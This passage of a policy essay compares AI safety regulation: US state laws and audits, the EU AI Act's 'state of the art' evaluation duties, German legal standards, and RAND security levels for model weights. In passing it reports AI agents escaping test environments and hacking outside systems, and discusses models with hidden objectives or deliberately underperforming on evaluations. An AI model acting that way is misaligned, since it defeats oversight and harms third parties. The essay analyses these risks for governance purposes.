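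A company may still pause releases without having promised to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The delay was for six weeks and was meant partly to prevent models from hacking without authorisation, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

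The pause is some evidence against the view that a company in a race will never slow down alone. But it held back a release, which is a smaller step than stopping development, and only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. So far, the state laws do little to require developers to do so.

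### How the state laws use the frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them, reduces the risks it finds, and governs the process.

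The laws do set some terms for the companies. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that uses the laws' lower figures, alongside its older policy, which addresses more extreme risks. Keeping two documents may make legal compliance clearer, but it could leave the more ambitious promises not covered by the law.

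Beyond such definitions, the laws mostly turn a company's own promises into legal duties. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill. The maximum is $1 million per violation. A company that skips a test for biological risks before a major release breaks the law if its framework says it will run the test before every such release, but not if the framework says only that it "may" run it.

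This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to 20 safety tests a year and completes 19, while another commits to five and completes all five. Only the first is in breach, even though it did nearly four times as much testing. Some companies have loosened the wording of their frameworks. In August 2025, for example, xAI replaced several uses of "would" with "may". That was before SB 53 became law, so the law can't have been the only cause. According to the Future of Life Institute, approaching legal deadlines have also led companies to publish fuller frameworks, though it thinks these have "weak teeth".

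SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of its policy as taking effect on 8 July, two versions after the one the index graded and less than five months after version 3 began. Frequent revision lets a framework keep pace with AI far better than a formal standard can, but it also means that a legal duty to keep a promise may last only until the company withdraws the promise.

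SB 53 does refer companies to standards other than their own. A framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The California Legislative Analyst's Office summarises this as a duty to describe alignment with recognised risk-management standards. The law does not require a company to meet any particular standard, but the duty to explain could become important once a good standard exists, because a company that ignores it will have to say so publicly. Until then, "industry-consensus best practices" mostly means whatever the companies agree on among themselves. The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding here because it calls for measurable risk levels.

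### What the auditors can check

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Because the companies write their own frameworks, auditors will find some promises in them much easier to check than others.

If a company commits in its framework to testing every new model for cyberattack skills before release and every six months afterward, an auditor can check this from the company's records. If the company also promises safeguards that are "robust against realistic attacks", the auditor must decide what counts as realistic and robust. If the company says that it may consider pausing, the auditor could at most ask for a record that somebody considered it.

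AI auditors will check each company against its own list of commitments, whereas auditors of aircraft software use the same list for every company. Two AI companies could therefore both pass after doing very different amounts of work. A clean audit would show that a company met its commitments, but customers may well take it to mean that the model is safe. Anthropic already arranges outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw almost no genuinely independent checking of the leading companies' safety evaluations, partly because some developers pay the people who test their models.

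California has passed two laws that lay some groundwork for auditing AI, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. While the first, SB 813, was still a bill, State Assembly staff noted that California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of advanced AI, and that is still true. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with the criteria for approving them due by May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). From 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards of independence.

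Under SB 813, an audit may help a developer that is sued over harm from an AI system, because the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. That wording seems wise, since an audit of a company's own promises can establish little.

### The case for disclosure first

The best argument for these modest laws is that nobody yet knows what a stricter one should require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, requires them to disclose those practices, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims.

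This resembles a required trial, in which a regulator lets companies choose their own methods but makes them publish the results. Publication lets regulators compare twelve frameworks, which they could not do if the companies' practices were private. They can see that G42 promises annual external audits and ask why others don't. Incident reports should add evidence about which safeguards fail. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours, as the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026.

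Most frameworks, however, give too few numbers for close comparison. Companies also write most of the disclosures themselves. Moses, who favours stronger regulation, complains that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, including cases of models acting on their own. If so, the state could collect many disclosures and still be poorly informed. Public bodies therefore need the means to verify what companies tell them, and the Carnegie report says that California has to become better able to evaluate and assess.

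The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a first step and does not treat disclosure as sufficient. It notes that risks that seemed hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models breaking into outside databases. Some of the report's contributors have since joined AI companies, including a writer who went to Anthropic and an adviser who went to OpenAI. That is a reason to examine its trust in industry expertise carefully, although the verification it calls for would be inconvenient for the companies.

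California's position has changed quickly. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. In November 2026 his office recommended similar measures in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

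The governor's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Those who favour disclosure first could say that the plan worked, because evidence emerged and policy followed. Critics could answer that the evidence came from accidents, some of which the vetoed bill might have prevented. Both may be right, but a state can't count on learning about every risk from accidents as survivable as these.

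### When a whole trade falls short

*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, offers a different answer to the evidence dilemma. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a trade's usual practice is often a fair guide to what is prudent, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Under this principle, an AI company that followed its own framework could still lose a negligence case, even if that framework was typical of the industry.

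Hand had good evidence for his conclusion. Suitable radios existed, were cheap and reasonably reliable, and could pick up weather forecasts that were already on the air. The decision therefore supports going beyond common practice when a better precaution is available, but it offers much less guidance on precautions that do not yet exist.

That reasoning would justify raising the expected standard from the median score of 18 per cent on the 65 criteria towards the 54 per cent that the best practices would reach together. If one company can arrange annual outside audits, a court or regulator can reasonably ask why a richer competitor has not. Some practices will not transfer easily, and a written promise is weaker proof of feasibility than a radio on a boat. But a company could no longer excuse the lack of a practice by saying that nobody else follows it, and in many cases that claim would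 be false.

The reasoning is of little use against hidden objectives, because no company has a dependable way to rule them out. A court might decide that releasing a model with hidden objectives was careless in itself, but it could not point to a better detector that the company should have bought. Courts also usually act after the harm, so a regulator that relied on lawsuits to raise the industry's standards would have to wait for somebody to be hurt. The barge and cargo owners could recover the value of their barges and coal, but an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

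## The EU AI Act: writing “state of the art” into the rules

A company can break the EU's AI Act by testing its most advanced models with outdated methods, even if every competitor uses the same methods and nobody has been hurt. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This legal standard refers to the best methods available, so it changes as methods improve. It lets lawmakers demand more than common practice without describing techniques that nobody has invented yet, though somebody still has to decide which methods are best.

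For AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices, the Act takes a more traditional approach. Lawmakers set broad duties and left a standards committee to work out the details. The committee was late, and lawmakers postponed the duties.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it over nine months for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show its compliance another way.

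The part on severe risks (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The lead drafters assumed this would cover 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

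The chapter defines "best practice" as what these companies accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The state of the art goes beyond that, to "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and may draw on best practice, the state of the art or something newer. METR (2025) reads the opening commitment, to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, as requiring developers to exceed best practice.

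Under a literal reading of the definition, if every signatory adopted the best known method and agreed that it was the best, that method would become best practice. The state of the art would then have to be something better, which might not exist. A sensible regulator would accept the best known method no matter how many companies used it.

Several of the chapter's measures use the state of the art as their standard. The most important is model evaluation, which must be "at least state-of-the-art". Testers must use techniques that minimise the risk of missing an ability the model has or being deceived by the model, for example when it deliberately does badly. They must also get at least as much out of the model as a likely attacker could, which means retraining it or connecting it to other software if an attacker could do so. Only seven of the twelve company frameworks METR compared in 2025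 included testing this rigorous.

Companies must also use state-of-the-art methods to estimate how probable and severe each harm is, though they may report the estimate as a word, such as "moderate" or "critical". Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so for some risks the state of the art may be little more than a structured survey of experts. A company could therefore fully comply with this measure and still have a very uncertain estimate.

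The framework of a signatory to the Code must also be state of the art as a whole. The signatory has to reassess it at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It can revise the framework, but the new version must still be state of the art. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes a justification.

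Companies must measure a danger with the best methods, but their safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people trying to get round them. According to the chapter's introductory text, "appropriate" will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company may also proceed with a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin, although it writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

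### How much of it companies already did

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with what companies were already doing. It draws on the safety frameworks, model reports and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies.

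This evidence suggests that the drafters mostly worked from topics the industry already recognised. But the study did not assess whether any company complied with the draft, and a passage can address the same topic as a measure while falling well short of what it requires. For example, a promise to consult outside experts is relevant to a rule about outside testing but does not satisfy it.

The final Code probably goes furthest beyond what companies do in requiring independent testing. Signatories must use evaluators who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of them. They must give these evaluators suitable access and enough time. Access may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days in most cases. A company can skip independent testing if its model is no riskier than one already found acceptable,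 or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Such independence was still rare a year after the Code came out.

The Code also requires risk levels to be measurable. OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices would be hard to defend under that requirement without a number or a test. Each company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. Such forecasts are not among the nine elements METR found in many of the frameworks.

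### How the yardstick moves, and how it can get stuck

Suppose the best published method for finding hidden objectives detects 8 out of 20 that researchers have planted in test models. A company uses that method and releases its model. A university then publishes a method that finds 14, and two other groups reproduce the result. The company's method is no longer state of the art, even though the text of the Code hasn't changed.

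The Safety and Security chapter also applies to models already on sale. A company must update its report on a model if it has grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The chapter lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example of such grounds. The company must usually update the reports on its most capable models every six months anyway. It must also record why it chose a particular method and give those reasons on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. An official could therefore ask why the company kept using a search that found 8 when one that found 14 was available.

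This avoids the main problem with a clause that says "show that the model has no hidden objectives". A company can comply by using the best search available, even if nobody can guarantee the result. So the company in the example would comply after switching to the better method, even though that method misses 6 of the 20 planted objectives.

The requirement rises only if someone improves the methods and others find out. A company that publishes a better but more expensive test raises the requirement for itself as well as its competitors, so it has some reason not to publish. The chapter's introductory text encourages companies to advance the state of the art but doesn't require them to share discoveries with competitors. Outside researchers can publish freely, but they often lack access to the models they need to study. If all the companies do equally little and outsiders can't do more, the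 forefront of research may be hardly better than common practice.

Officials can also keep requirements low by choosing the easiest way to determine the state of the art. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, explains in *Implementing the “state of the art”* that it can be determined from existing national or international standards, or from examples that have succeeded in practice. This is practical for office computers, but for a risk that no standard covers yet, it would lead officials back to whatever companies are already doing. Industry bodies may encourage this. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, a study of the phrase in computer security law, observes that these bodies have an interest in getting officials to approve what they regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

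When the Commission published the Code, the lead drafters asked for regular reviews of the text, for example every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases. They did not expect the “state of the art” criterion alone to keep the rules current.

### The three steps in German law

German courts have considered such wording for much longer. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar with a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only if it took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something so dangerous, and referred the question to Germany's highest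 constitutional court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law and described three ways a legislature can tie a law to changing technology, each more demanding than the one before.

When a law refers to the generally accepted rules of technology, officials and judges only have to find out what most practitioners think. This approach is easy to apply but lags behind new developments. Schmitz traces the idea to building law, where a method had to be proven in practice but not necessarily the best available. German courts presume that published technical standards meet this level, although a party can argue otherwise.

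If a law instead refers to the state of the art, a method can count before most practitioners have accepted it or practice has confirmed it. But the court noted that this makes it harder for officials and judges to establish the facts. They may have to take sides in disputes between engineers.

The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to the state of science and technology. Under this standard, precautions must follow the latest scientific findings, even if nobody can build them yet. BMUV's *Constitution and laws*, an explanation by the German environment ministry, quotes the court's conclusion: "If these precautions are not yet technically possible, the licence cannot be issued". Confusingly, the ministry's English version calls this level the "state-of-the-art of science and technology".

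| Yardstick | What officials have to establish | If no adequate protection exists yet |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | The usual methods are enough |
| State of the art | The most effective method that is available | The best available method is enough |
| State of science and technology | What the latest science shows to be necessary | The authorities must refuse the licence |

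A safeguard can move along this scale as it matures. Schmitz cites TeleTrust, a German computer security association, which describes a new measure as beginning as scientific knowledge, becoming state of the art when it reaches the market, and joining the generally accepted rules once it is widespread and recognised. Eventually it loses that recognition, and people can no longer rely on it. Methods for examining a model's internals for signs of a hidden objective are mostly still close to the scientific knowledge stage.

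Even the strictest level does not require zero risk. According to BMUV, the court required that harm to life, health and property be "practically ruled out". It held that all citizens had to bear the uncertainty that remained because human knowledge is limited. The court added that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible consequences get worse. This leaves a good deal of judgement to the licensing authority. The court thought the authority was better placed than parliament to assess risks and keep adjusting the precautions.

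The judges defended this vagueness, arguing that fixing a rigid safety standard, "if that is even possible", would hold back both technology and protection. Six years earlier, the Sixth Circuit had demanded much more precision of the American airbag rule. The two courts were interpreting different laws, but the timing of the decision on compliance may also matter. Vague wording is fairer to a company when an official has to make that decision in advance. An applicant for a reactor licence learns whether the precautions are sufficient before starting the reactor, whereas a carmaker could discover that it had failed a vague test only after selling the cars, and then face penalties.

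### Where the Code stands

The Code's "best practice" resembles the generally accepted rules of technology, since both depend on what practitioners accept. But here the practitioners are a handful of companies assessing their own products, while German building law could draw on a whole profession.

Its "state of the art" mostly matches the German level of the same name, although the phrase "forefront of relevant research" might seem to include methods that exist only in a laboratory. But the measures require companies to use state-of-the-art methods, and a company can't use a technique that doesn't exist yet. *The T.J. Hooper* would fit here too, because the radios the tugs lacked were already on sale.

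The Code is also stricter than some other European laws that refer to the "state of the art". The EU's data protection law requires organisations to consider the state of the art alongside cost and the nature of the risk. The Code calls for evaluations that are "at least" state of the art, which leaves less room to use cost as a reason for falling short.

One measure resembles the strictest German level. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must act, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. So if no known safeguard could make a model acceptably safe, the company would have to hold it back, much as the German authorities would have to refuse to license a reactor.

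A company does not need a licence to release a model. It sets the criteria itself and decides whether it has met them. It has to send the AI Office its report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, though it can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may well disagree with the company's decision after reading the report, but people may already be using the model by then.

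The difference would matter most for hidden objectives. Suppose the best search still misses a third of planted objectives, and an undetected one could lead a model to do serious damage. Under the state of the art, the company would run the search and report the result. Under the state of science and technology, an official would ask whether science offers a way to practically rule out such damage. If it didn't, the model would stay off the market until somebody found one or the company restricted its use enough that a hidden objective could do little harm. Applied strictly, this standard could stop every frontier model for years. Germany could accept it more easily for nuclear reactors because the country could generate electricity in other ways and engineers already understood fairly well how a reactor can fail.

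The phrase can even protect a company. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, Schmitz explains, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. If nobody can detect hidden objectives, that ignorance would help a company relying on a defence of this kind, although a reactor operator would lose its licence for the same ignorance.

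### Who decides what the state of the art is

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which methods qualify as state of the art, or what to do when people disagree. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose an answer in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. Their memo comes from the research group Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society. Experts in AI and other high-risk fields discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025.

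Eder and colleagues argue mainly from the Code's definitions. Best practice is what the companies accept, so if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, the companies' acceptance can't also establish the state of the art. They want the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, to establish it instead. Anyone could propose a better method, as long as the evidence holds up under peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts. Relying on expert validation would also remove the odd consequence of the Code's definition that a method loses its status once every company has adopted it.

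A method would have to meet three criteria, which the memo bases on earlier EU law:

- It must be available, meaning technically feasible for companies to adopt. Its inventor would not always have to publish it in full, since some details could help attackers.
- It must be proportionate, with a good balance between how well it works and how much it costs.
- It must be verifiable, so that people outside the company can check the claims made for it.

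The proportionality test will probably cause the most argument. The Future Society (2026), in its summary of the memo, describes it as a place on the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". In a hypothetical comparison, method A finds 12 of 20 planted objectives and costs €1 million per model, method B finds 10 and costs €2 million, and method C finds 15 and costs €20 million. The test rules out B because A finds more and costs less. A and C are both on the frontier, and choosing C means paying an extra €19 million per model to find three more objectives. Under the memo, high or uncertain risk would justify more demanding measures, even at greater cost. That favours C for a model that could do great harm, although officials would still have to decide how much cost is too much.

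The memo proposes that someone monitor where current methods are inadequate, for instance because a new risk has appeared. Companies and outside researchers would then develop methods to fill those gaps and send their evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel. The AI Office would judge whether a method meets the criteria and announce the result. It could ask the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act, for an opinion on contested or especially important claims. The AI Office would also keep a register of state-of-the-art methods, with restricted access to sensitive details.

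A register would make the yardstick much easier to apply. Companies would know in advance what the AI Office expects, which would partly answer the objection to penalising them under a vague rule. But as with an ordinary standard, companies could treat the register as a checklist, and an entry could become outdated if the AI Office was slow to replace it. On balance the register seems worth having, since the AI Office could change an entry without the committee votes that a formal standard needs.

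The availability criterion also has a drawback. By ruling out measures that are "purely aspirational", Eder and colleagues choose the middle level of the German scale. A company could use their process to decide which search for hidden objectives to run, but if every available search is poor, only the company's own decision about acceptable risk could prevent release.

On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most work in academia, and they serve renewable 24-month terms, as the European Commission explains. Their fields include evaluating what models can do and reducing the risks. They can warn the Commission about a model they suspect poses a specific risk across the EU.

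The AI Office may not have enough staff to run such a process. When the Code came out, its lead drafters praised the staff but thought there were too few of them, and wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier, which would have to be the first step in the memo's process.

### High-risk systems: a law that had to wait for its standards

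The Act's rules on high-risk systems cover uses such as screening job applicants, assessing credit and operating medical devices. Lawmakers wrote the duties first, requiring, for example, that a system have an appropriate level of accuracy and that people be able to oversee it. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were supposed to turn these duties into requirements that companies could test their systems against.

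In May 2023, the Commission asked two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline. In October 2025, the two bodies took exceptional steps to speed up the work, including allowing a draft to be published after one successful national vote instead of the usual two. They hoped to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The first high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so even under that plan companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

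The delay had several causes besides slow formal consensus. The Commission made its request about a year before lawmakers adopted the Act, so the committee started work on requirements that could still change. The committee also couldn't simply copy international standards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that these mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. How much error to tolerate when software screens job applicants is also partly a political question, and engineers on a committee have no special authority to answer it.

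The EU then postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. Duties for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

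Postponing was reasonable, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. But the people these systems assess must wait longer for protection, without interim limits like those the EPA set when it gave carmakers an extra year.

The Code took nine months, but its drafters had an easier task than the committee. They were writing for perhaps 15 companies, most of which already had safety frameworks, while the committee was writing for thousands of businesses in unrelated sectors. The drafters could also write "at least state-of-the-art" wherever a detailed method was missing and leave the method for later, whereas the committee was supposed to supply it. Some of the work that delayed the high-risk standards therefore remains to be done for frontier models, and the AI Office and its advisers will have to do it.

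### What the Commission can enforce

That postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

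The Commission can also demand information and documents, including in response to a warning from the Scientific Panel. According to the Future of Life Institute, panel members may carry out evaluations for the Commission. An official evaluation does not depend on what a company chose to promise, so the EU can check the company's claims in a way that California and New York largely cannot.

Strictly speaking, the Commission enforces the Act and not the Code, so a company that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, still has to evaluate its models with methods that reflect the state of the art. The Commission might argue that a company had tested a model with a weak method when a better one was available. The company could reply that none of its competitors used the better method. That would be a good defence if the law referred only to best practice. Under the state of the art, it would be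 a poor defence if the Commission could prove that the better method worked and was available at the time. A public register would make such a case much easier to bring.

The first cases may depend on whether the Act's exemption for research covers companies' testing of their own AI. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption covers such testing. Both companies signed the Code, which covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and it can't extend the Commission's powers beyond what the Act gives it.

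## Security levels for model weights: specifying protection ahead of practice

The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also agreed to protect their models from theft. The drafters could draw on five security levels set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Each level is meant to stop stronger attackers than the one below. RAND described the highest level even though it thought nobody could reach it yet. A standard based on such levels could require a lower one now and publish a higher one as a target.

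### What a thief gains

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the product of nearly everything a company has spent on it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with the weights could use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer could not get it back. According to RAND, the weights of at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked.

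Companies have their own reasons to prevent the theft of model weights, which they lack for many other safeguards, but they may still spend too little on security because others would bear much of the harm from a theft.

The weights are also easier to guard than a company's ideas. An engineer can remember a model's design, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only network connection out of the building carries one megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days.

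### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Eight were probably feasible only for states. The researchers generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which an attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks.

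| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storing weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
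| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A company can't make up for a gap in one area with extra effort in another, because a thief needs only one way in. If a researcher leaves a spare copy of the weights on a laptop, the guards at the data centre do not protect that copy.

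RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Companies also needed more research before they could serve customers from a model protected at that level. But RAND had left out measures that required novel research or might prove infeasible, so SL5 was closer to existing technology than a requirement to rule out hidden objectives would be.

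The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND presented its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a regulator who adopted them unchanged would be treating them as more than RAND claimed they were.

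### Drafting the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into a specification. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026. The task force's online version, updated on 4 June 2026, contains 43 controls.

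The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of public research. To withstand this, a company would keep its weights in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there. People would enter the protected area through double doors, and two authorised people would always have to be present. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft even if the other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

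The draft standard is anticipatory for AI companies, but much of it is established practice elsewhere. The building rules come from American requirements for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and the controls extend a NIST catalogue that high-security organisations already use. For each control, the draft reproduces NIST's text and then adds what SL5 requires.

Data from outside a company can contain hidden attacks on models trained on it, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Their draft therefore requires companies to isolate incoming data, screen it and invest in better detection. An auditor could check these process requirements, but a company that passes could still have attacks in its data.

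Other requirements depend on suppliers. An AI chip would have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls its host computer or physically attacks the chip. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't design against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them well in advance. Carmakers similarly depended on others to supply the unleaded petrol that catalytic converters needed.

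The draft also leaves large questions open. Private employers may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. Training one model across distant sites may become impossible if nobody can secure the network links between them. The acknowledgments list security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, but this neither implies that they endorse everything in the draft nor commits either company to follow it.

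The timetable may be too slow. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A company that reached SL5 in 2029 could already have had a model capable of this work for a year without the protection designed for it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

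Part of the goal may already be achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that companies could build today with proven technologies to run finished models. Its users would have to accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Such a centre wouldn't solve the harder problem of protecting a model while researchers are developing it or millions of customers are using it.

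### What companies promise

Company frameworks were much less specific when the Future of Life Institute compared them in late 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework referred to RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 but did not list the measures for each, because the company expected them to "evolve substantially". Anthropic's May 2025 policy used its own scale. Its ASL-3 security standard, which applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, specified which attackers it did and did not cover, but described the protections as broad outcomes rather than measurable steps. OpenAI's April 2025 framework gave only illustrative examples of security controls. The reviewers found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

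Those documents describe aims, so comparing them can't show how well anyone guards the weights. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that the companies' actual levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A company that allowed this would fall short of SL2, however good its other defences were.

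Anthropic's 2026 policy separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Numbered security levels would suit a policy like this, because a company could promise SL3 for itself and recommend SL4 for everyone. An auditor could then hold the company to SL3, but SL4 would bind nobody until a regulator or the other companies adopted it.

### The level that disappeared from the EU Code

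The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" for unreleased weights, and higher goals such as SL4 or SL5 as specified in the detailed measures.

Under the final Code of July 2025, which names no security level, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The company then applies a list of security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* notes that the duties include outside security reviews and exercises in which testers try to break in. The Code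 still cites the RAND report, but only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures against.

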